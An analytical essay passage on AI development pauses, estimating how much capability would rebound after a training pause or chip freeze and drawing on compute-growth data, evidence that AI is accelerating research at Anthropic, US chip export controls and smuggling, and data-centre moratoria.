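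A complete chip freeze holds back both C and E. Research on the existing chips still improves algorithms, but more and more slowly. If the stock of chips then resumes its old rate of growth, capability follows roughly its old path, delayed by about the length of the freeze. So the two simple models from *Cruxes for overhang* may describe two different policies.

The equations leave out what companies learn from large training runs, so they overstate the rebound from a training pause. They also treat compute as the only limit on algorithmic research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research improve AI ever faster without more chips. That assumption was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. If such systems can do much more with a fixed stock of chips, a chip freeze would slow algorithmic progress less than the model implies, although the systems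 and their experiments would still need chips.

A chip freeze would also take time to work. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, frontier companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two after growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share of it. A freeze on only the largest buyers would also leave out much of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A company that could not buy chips might rent them from a cloud provider that could, so a freeze would have to cover rentals too.

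Even a broad freeze would not remove the rebound entirely. Chip designers would keep working, so the first chips sold after the freeze would be better than the last ones sold before it. For that reason, one commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* would rather pause chip factories. A five-year delay in opening a factory is hard to make up, while software developers can recover lost time much more easily.

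### Resuming from a worse position

Catch-up is only one way a pause could backfire. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that the industry might be more dangerous after a pause than before it. He wrote it in spring 2026, after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction.

Leicht thinks AI development currently has three fortunate features. There is little compute overhang, because each technical advance has come about as soon as the hardware allowed, so progress has to wait for infrastructure that governments can see. Several private companies lead the field, rather than a government or a monopolist. And democracies control most of the supply chain. He would rather not put these conditions at risk with a pause, after which investors who had lost money might stay away, while governments that had overlooked AI the first time would know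 its value.

Leicht's argument is strongest against a pause in the United States alone. Compute, capital and talent would move abroad, perhaps to countries where voters have less say. A treaty could prevent that, but even one country outside it could become a haven for AI development. He expects politicians facing an election to pass the popular domestic part and leave the treaty for later. The bill restricts exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, but he thinks this fails to deal with chips already abroad or supply chains that move.

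A published reply rejects the comparison with a deck of cards, arguing that the purpose of a pause is to buy time to improve the situation, not to draw a new future at random. It also disputes the fortunate features, because competition between several companies also makes them hurry, and control of the supply chain matters little if everyone is likely to lose the race. According to the reply, overhang is a minor concern compared with the acceleration that will come once AI can do AI research without people. The reply also argues that the national security establishment would resist a US-only pause, so the president would either veto it or seek an international one.

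Leicht accepted that he had not developed the comparison well and gave a more specific reason for it. He argued that a pause would hit companies whose finances depend on continued expansion. Some compute would go to other uses, and determined developers would look for methods that need less compute and are harder to monitor. This is a better argument because it explains how a pause could change who builds AI and how. But it partly conflicts with the fear of a sudden leap, because the more a pause damages investment and scatters staff, the less anyone can catch up when it ends. Both dangers are possible, but the same pause is unlikely to bring out the worst of both.

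The reply is right that a pause could leave the world better placed if governments and companies used the time well. Leicht's argument is stronger on politics, since whoever passes a pause may care more about jobs or electricity bills than about how the time is used. Neither side offers evidence from an actual pause.

### Acting before the limit and before its end

Firms respond to a limit before it begins. In the example market, if buyers learn a year ahead that the government will limit next year's production to 40 units, and the good costs nothing to store, they buy extra now as long as that is cheaper than waiting. They store nearly seven units, and the price is about $53 in both years. Consumption in the year of the limit falls from 50 units to about 47 instead of 40, so early buying undoes two-thirds of the intended cut.

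Computing time can't be stored, but chips last for years and trained models can be kept for later use. Companies that expected a training pause would therefore bring forward their largest runs, and companies that expected a chip freeze would order early. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would leave enough time for both. A limit announced in advance could thus speed up AI development before slowing it down. Nixon's officials avoided this problem in 1971 by keeping their plans secret.

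People also act on when they expect a limit to end, as cattle owners did in 1973. AI companies could prepare data, test methods on small models and reserve data centres during a pause, so that they could start a large run on the day it ended. In the rebound model, this preparation raises k, the speed of return.

A firm end date also allows the causes of AI growth to continue during a pause. If chipmakers and investors are sure that a pause will last 90 days, they have little reason to cancel a factory or data centre that takes years to build. One critic of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* thought a pause would deter people from entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue. Certainty about the end date made the 1971 freeze easier to bear, but it would probably make the rebound after an AI pause larger.

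Governments could soften the rebound by lifting the limit in stages. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs, instead of a ceiling that ends all at once. If the rules allowed no more than two points of progress a month after the one-year pause in the first row of the table, developers would need six months to make up the missed points instead of four and a half. Progress would peak at twice its normal speed instead of more than three times. Regulators would find a limit on monthly progress hard to carry out, because they can count chips and FLOP much more easily than points of capability.

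## Measured growth in chips and algorithms, and what a six-month pause would leave

How far AI would rebound after a pause depends on what keeps growing during it. The rebound model used invented numbers for this growth, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 can replace some of them. These measurements are fairly good for chips but poor for algorithms, which is a problem because algorithms now seem to account for much of the recent speed-up.

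### The stock of chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI, estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts and sales figures. It measures the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth seems to have slowed a little. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth over the latest year at 2.6 times, on a slightly different measure.

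Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were in use by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Peak speed is also a poor measure of capacity for some kinds of work. The capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on speed, grew 4.6-fold in the year when compute grew 2.6-fold.

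The leading companies' computing capacity has grown faster than the world total. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly fourfold growth each year. Press reports of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing give a similar total for 2025. Outside forecasts of power capacity imply that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity would each grow about fourfold in 2026.

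The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster still, by about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 4 to 6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. When a developer doesn't publish a run's total compute, researchers can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Data on closed models has been thin since early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

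### Where the compute goes

Experiments and inference probably take more of a company's compute than the final runs that a training pause would stop.

In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had started the year with about 500,000 chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports his view that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". Half the chips for three months is only an eighth of the year's compute, and less if the company buys more chips. One estimate in the same article puts inference at 44 percent of compute. That would leave over 40 percent for experiments and other training, even in a year with a final run so large that OpenAI did not attempt it.

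These shares are rough and may have changed since. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that frontier companies publish how they allocate compute, and included a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Why the chips would keep coming

Compute takes longer to add as the amounts get larger. Epoch AI gives these rough lead times, from the decision to invest until the compute is available:

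| Way of adding compute | Size of investment at which it matters | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

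xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in only 122 days, but as of November 2026 *Trends in AI* still gives about two years as the time to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt.

If a data centre takes two years to build, any that opens during a six-month pause was started at least 18 months before the pause began. Its owner would already have spent much of the money and would probably finish it. Most chips due to arrive in those six months would also be on order already. A pause that frightened investors would therefore reduce the supply of compute mainly one or two years later, after the pause had ended.

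A freeze on chip purchases would take effect much sooner, because it would stop deliveries to buildings that could already house them. Construction could continue, however, so the companies might end the freeze with empty halls and power connections ready for chips.

### Does research need large experiments?

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than chip sales. The direct method is to find how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one's score, but companies keep their best methods secret. A looser indicator is the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI found that this price has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, but it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. That range is too wide to establish a rate of algorithmic progress, so the rate of 3 times a year in the example below is only illustrative.

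What a pause would do to that rate depends on how researchers find improvements. They come up with ideas, write code to test them and run the tests on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for this that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company's research compute falls by half and its labour, including work by AI, stays the same, progress continues at 73 percent of its former speed. To halve the speed, the company would have to lose nearly four-fifths of its research compute. A ban on the largest final runs would take away far less than that, and it might free some chips for experiments. The research cap that Larsen and Dean describe would have a much larger effect, because it would cut capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent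 of compute. If experiments shrank in proportion, progress would drop to about 58 percent of its former speed.

The exponents are assumed rather than measured, and the equation treats a thousand small experiments as equal to one large one with the same total compute. Researchers worry about that difference because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If they can confirm an improvement only in a run above the legal threshold, a pause would stop much more research than the equation implies.

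Most of the work appears to happen below that scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that companies want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long and expensive run, according to Transformer. That summer OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less compute for pretraining (the first, text-based stage) than GPT-4.5 had. OpenAI relied more on training the model to reason, which at the time gave similar gains for far less compute. xAI, by contrast, used more data to pretrain Grok 4 than any earlier developer had used, but the model did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms.

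Progress has also sped up without a matching change in the growth of training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first doubled about every 7 months, but doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025. The post warns that the choice of tasks may explain the faster doubling. Frontier training compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

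This evidence is indirect. GPT-5 still needed a good deal of compute, and by late 2025 the compute used to train models to reason had grown and was becoming comparable to that used for pretraining. A pause that counted only pretraining would have missed most of what made GPT-5 better.

### How much AI has sped up the research

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside evidence on the pace of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

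The main measure is a capability index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

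METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI help with research, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

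Tadepalli thinks METR's figure of 80 percent is too high. A company whose researchers get more done with AI has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and part of the gain then comes from the chips. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of progress, and labour accounts for 55 percent of that increase, measured in logarithms. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI's labour, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is under half. If he is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

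The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The doubling METR found could come from Anthropic making the same one-off change in method later than OpenAI, in which case AI help would explain little of it.

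Independent measurements don't settle the matter. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by November the newest Claude model had scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One model above a trend is weak evidence, but it supports METR's view. A speed-up of some kind at Anthropic looks likely, but its cause is much less certain.

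### A six-month example

Suppose a leading company's compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's has, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. The effective size of its training runs then grows by a factor of 12 each year, or 3.46 (the square root of 12) every six months. The company would give up that growth in a six-month training pause.

Now suppose chips keep arriving during the pause and algorithms advance at half their normal speed. The company's compute doubles in six months, and its algorithms become 1.32 times as efficient instead of 1.73 times. On the day the pause ends, it can start a run effectively 2.63 times larger than before. Because growth multiplies, the fair comparison uses logarithms. The logarithm of 2.63 is 78 percent of the logarithm of 3.46, so about 78 percent of the lost growth is available at once. In general:

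share available = (c + r × a) / (c + a)

Here c and a are the logarithms of yearly growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency, and r is the speed of algorithmic progress during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. The length of the pause cancels out, so a one-year pause would also leave 78 percent available if the rates stayed the same. The missing 22 percent would equal 2.6 months of normal progress, compared with 1.3 months for a six-month pause.

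The table repeats the calculation with current figures, first for a training pause and then for one that also freezes chip purchases. In both cases, algorithms advance at half speed.

| Yearly growth in compute and algorithms | Growth forgone in six months | Available if chips accumulate | Available if chips are frozen too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 times (illustrative) | 3.5 times | 78% | 22% |
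| 5 and 3 times (trend in training runs) | 3.9 times | 80% | 20% |
| 2.6 and 3 times (world compute, latest year) | 2.8 times | 73% | 27% |
| 4 and 36 times (progress twice as fast) | 12 times | 64% | 36% |

The choice of compute figure makes little difference, but the acceleration in the last row matters more. If total progress doubled on a log scale, from 12 to 144 times a year, while compute still grew only 4 times, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 36. That factor is inferred rather than measured, and it assumes that points on Anthropic's index track the logarithm of effective compute and that algorithms caused the whole acceleration. With the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found across all developers, the algorithmic factor would be about 8 and the share available 70 percent.

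If the pause also froze chips, the company in the illustrative case would resume nearly five months behind instead of 1.3. The gap could be slightly larger, because its researchers would also go without new chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's equation, this would reduce the 22 percent to about 19. But the calculation assumes that no backlog of chips builds up. If manufacturers kept producing chips and stored them, companies could buy many of them as soon as the freeze ended and fill the data centres finished during the freeze.

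The 78 percent matches one of Frye and Gordon's estimates of how far prices returned after the controls, but only by coincidence. They estimated their share from prices after the event, while this one follows from assumed rates and describes what companies could do rather than predicting what they would do.

### The first run after the pause

Companies could not use the accumulated compute immediately, because a large run takes months. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. If runs take three months and a six-month pause stops those already under way, no new frontier model appears for nine months.

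Suppose that without the pause, new models would have arrived steadily, each using the compute and algorithms available when its run began. By the end of the ninth month, the best existing model would be nine months of progress behind where it would otherwise have been. In the illustrative case, the gap would fall at once to about 1.3 months when the first run after the pause finished. If the rules let companies finish runs already under way, the gap would peak at six months. A company could shorten the wait for a new model by saving a half-finished one when the pause began and resuming training when it ended, so the rules would have to cover saved models too.

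Regulators therefore could not judge the rebound on the day the pause ended, or for some months afterwards.

### What could overturn the result

During a pause, companies might shift chips from training to inference (running models for customers). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for model-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting chips had risen by about 30 percent that year. If inference grew during the pause until training's share of a company's compute had fallen by a quarter, the company could recover 55 percent of the lost growth when training resumed, rather than 78 percent. It could move chips back to training by turning customers away, and might do so if a rival was about to start a larger run.

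Research might also have sped up further without the pause. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and a pause would keep companies from training better AI research assistants. If algorithmic progress would otherwise have doubled in speed over the six months, companies would forgo more growth during the pause, and only 64 percent of that growth would be available afterwards. Forecasts of this kind have been unreliable, though. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

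The size of the rebound depends most on how fast algorithms advance during the pause. If research continued at full speed, all of the lost growth would be available on resumption, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If research stopped, 56 percent would be available at the illustrative rates, but only 28 percent if algorithms had been improving 36-fold a year. So the more AI speeds up research, the more the rebound depends on which research the rules allow.

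Regulators could shrink the rebound by setting a low threshold. The pause would then cover large experiments as well as final runs, which would slow research. Inspectors would also have many more runs to check, at more companies.

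## Records of real limits on computing capacity

Governments have limited computing capacity in two ways. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and since 2019 several cities and countries have temporarily stopped new data centres. Both resemble a hardware freeze more than the wage and price controls do, because they limit quantities and affect the same chips and companies. But their goals differ from slowing AI everywhere. The export controls are meant to keep China behind the United States, while the moratoria were meant to protect land and electricity grids. A moratorium could therefore still achieve its goal if a company moved its planned data centre to another country.

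### A threshold and the chips designed to pass under it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022. The rule covered chips that both calculated very fast and exchanged data very quickly with other chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Slower links make a large training run less efficient, but the new versions did AI calculations as fast as the originals.

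A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the rule were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. So in its first year the limit did little to restrict what a Chinese company could train. The price controls, by contrast, had their strongest effect in the first 90 days and ran into more trouble later.

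The October 2023 rule scored chips by total processing performance, regardless of link speed. This score is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, and an H100 scores about 15,800. BIS also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without that limit, a buyer could have combined four small chips scoring 4,000 each to do roughly the work of one H100.

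Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed but very fast memory, which suits inference. Because some training also involves inference, the H20 was more useful for training than its peak speed suggests. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, these chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

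| Date | Change in US rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for the fastest, best-connected chips | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | New test of speed and density | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Resellers in China did more than $1 billion of business in smuggled chips in about three months |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15 percent of proceeds going to the US government | Beijing discouraged purchases |
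| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a stronger chip | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Licence required for chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Too early to tell |

Part of the problem was that BIS wanted to limit AI training but regulated chip features that Nvidia could change with little loss of training performance. A cap on the total FLOP in a training run would be harder to design around, because total FLOP is closer to what the regulator wants to limit.

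### Buying before the deadline

Chinese companies bought chips ahead of the restrictions they expected. By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*. BIS published the new rule in October with 30 days' notice, and Nvidia tried to bring forward deliveries planned for 2024. The government then told the company that the rule applied to its chips immediately. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese orders for 2024 exceeded $5 billion.

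The rush for H20s in early 2025 was larger. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* said those three companies alone wanted about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. On April 9 the government told Nvidia it needed an export licence. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter, less than a third of the reported orders, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that no longer had buyers.

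Early buying therefore weakened the limit less than one would expect from the order books, because Nvidia could not deliver a year's supply in a few months. When companies complained in 2022 that they had had no time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile supercomputer parts and acquire important chipmaking equipment.

Secrecy was only partial, however. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes time to develop its rules, which can alert companies that a restriction is coming. China had also approved an Nvidia takeover in 2020 on condition that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of its chips. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would give buyers far more time than any of these rules did, and chip factories could fill the extra orders in that time.

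### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first takes the known allegations of missing or diverted chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells. Reporters counted 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, many dealing in a few dozen chips at a time.

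The first method depends heavily on two allegations, which make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. US prosecutors charged several people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company, most of them to China. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth arrived there. The other allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could later account for about 86,000. No court had ruled on either case when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. The scaling is also largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

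Other evidence still makes large-scale smuggling likely. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but seldom by that much. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had independently estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's second method borrows from the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

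Chip smuggling seems to have risen when export rules tightened and fallen when they loosened. By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power of smuggled chips tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because the H20 restriction made smuggling more profitable and partly because smugglers had moved to faster chips. When the United States lifted that restriction in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. Evasion of the 1970s price controls also grew when ceilings were furthest below what buyers would pay.

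This evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that firms evade limits even when there are few firms to watch. Nearly all the controlled chips came from one designer, yet hundreds of thousands may have reached forbidden buyers. But those buyers and most of the middlemen were outside American jurisdiction. US inspectors enforcing a domestic training pause could visit the data centres and question the staff. They would also be looking for tens of thousands of chips working together, which are much harder to hide than a shipment of a few hundred.

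### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often use one in another country, usually without breaking the law. In October 2023, BIS wrote that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. That year's rule required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were, but did not stop independent cloud companies from renting them computing time.

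Rented chips now provide a large part of the computing capacity China uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and finds that most of it comes from Chinese-made chips and computing rented abroad.

The US government took three years to act on what BIS had seen. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have restricted Chinese access to foreign data centres. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. That left some companies unsure whether the older licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied, and BIS did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites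 a single anonymous industry source who thought that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime. Some of those chips may also be in the smuggling figures.

In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with "significant" compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Significant" means a total performance score above 12 million, counted across linked data centres. An H100 scores 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would need over ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could still rent enough chips below the threshold for many experiments and a good deal of inference. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to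 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The delay had political causes as well as technical ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, although BIS has to enforce it. An international AI pause would face the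 same kind of bargaining, since the governments enforcing it would also want things from each other.

### When the rules loosened

If the effect of a limit disappears when the limit ends, Chinese companies should have bought chips unusually fast after each of the two relaxations. The United States allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, and in January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse applications for stronger chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The new limit was a performance score of 21,000, which is high enough to include the H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 is as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory.

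The Chinese government prevented the rebound by raising security concerns about the H20 and later withholding approval for large imports of the H200, as it tried to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended in October and then stopped shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether it would resume. At a price of around $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys only about 80,000 chips, so Nvidia must have sold most of the 600,000 earlier or not yet counted them as sales.

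Those 600,000 chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. If Beijing let them in, the compute inside China would rise by roughly 30 percent from its level at the end of that year, so one government decision is holding back a rebound.

This is poor evidence about what would happen after an AI pause, because an American company would want to use its chips once the pause ended, and no government would be telling it to refuse them. But the case shows that a limit can change the plans of those it restricts. China already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and the controls gave it a stronger reason to accept a slower recovery to build one.

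### What DeepSeek shows about scarcity

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, and some argued that they had backfired.

R1 is weak evidence about the export controls in force when it was released. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023, and reportedly trained an impressive earlier model on A100s it had stockpiled before October 2022, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025). Both models mainly show the effects of the first threshold and of early buying.

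Some people think scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. The company built R1 on a model called V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (word fragment). It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with about 2,000 H800s in roughly two months. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of what the largest American training runs used at the time. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s, and DeepSeek's engineers recovered some of the lost speed by reserving part of each chip to manage communication, the kind of response that a quantity limit encourages.

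Others think scarcity mostly held Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative, in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, these could not support training at the frontier because they went to many developers and often had defects. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

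I think the second reading is stronger, though the two are compatible. Scarcity probably changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, and their workaround for slow links would have been pointless on unrestricted chips. But American companies without that limit were also making training cheaper, and they could copy DeepSeek's published methods and run them on many more chips. Chinese companies tried to order $16 billion of H20s a few weeks after R1 came out, which they would not have done if a shortage of chips were a net advantage.

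DeepSeek's work is evidence that algorithms keep improving when hardware is restricted. It can't show how fast, because nobody knows what the company would have achieved with more chips. DeepSeek also had enough chips for experiments, which a training pause with a strict hardware freeze might not allow.

The controls seem to have reduced China's share of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of it at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and the share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's broader total, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about 14 percent of Epoch AI's world figure. American companies were spending heavily in the same years, so China's share might have fallen somewhat even without the controls. But the size of Chinese companies' orders before each deadline suggests that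 they would have bought far more if they could.

### Moratoria on data centres in Amsterdam, Singapore and Dublin

Cities and countries that stopped new data centres mostly did so because of electricity. In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer announced a pause of about a year. Singapore stopped approving new data centres the same year. Around Dublin, the grid operator in effect stopped offering data centres new connections, though there was no formal ban.

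| Place | Period | Main reason | What ended or replaced it | Building afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 to mid-2020 | Scarce land and grid capacity | Rules on location, efficiency and total growth | Resumed within the new limits |
| Singapore | 2019 to January 2022 | Electricity use and carbon emissions | A competition for small amounts of capacity, with efficiency standards | About 80 megawatts awarded in 2023, and at least 300 more promised in 2024 |
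| Dublin area | From about 2021 | Fear of power shortages | Rules of December 2025 that make new data centres supply their own generation or storage | Too early to tell |

None of these limits reduced computing capacity at first, because projects that already had permits or grid contracts went ahead. The clearest example is Ireland, where data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2023, although the grid operator had all but closed Dublin to new ones. The first price freeze worked within days, but a ban on new construction mainly affects capacity a few years later, so a one-year ban may end before it has any visible effect.

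There was no clear rebound either, because all three authorities replaced the stop with a permanent system of rationing or conditions. Singapore had more than 1,000 megawatts of data centres when it resumed approvals, so the 80 megawatts it awarded in 2023, four years after the moratorium began, added less than 8%. This fits Heninger's argument that temporary bans rarely end cleanly. Developers can rush to build after a moratorium only if the government lets them, and the grid, whose limits had justified the moratorium, was still short of capacity afterwards.

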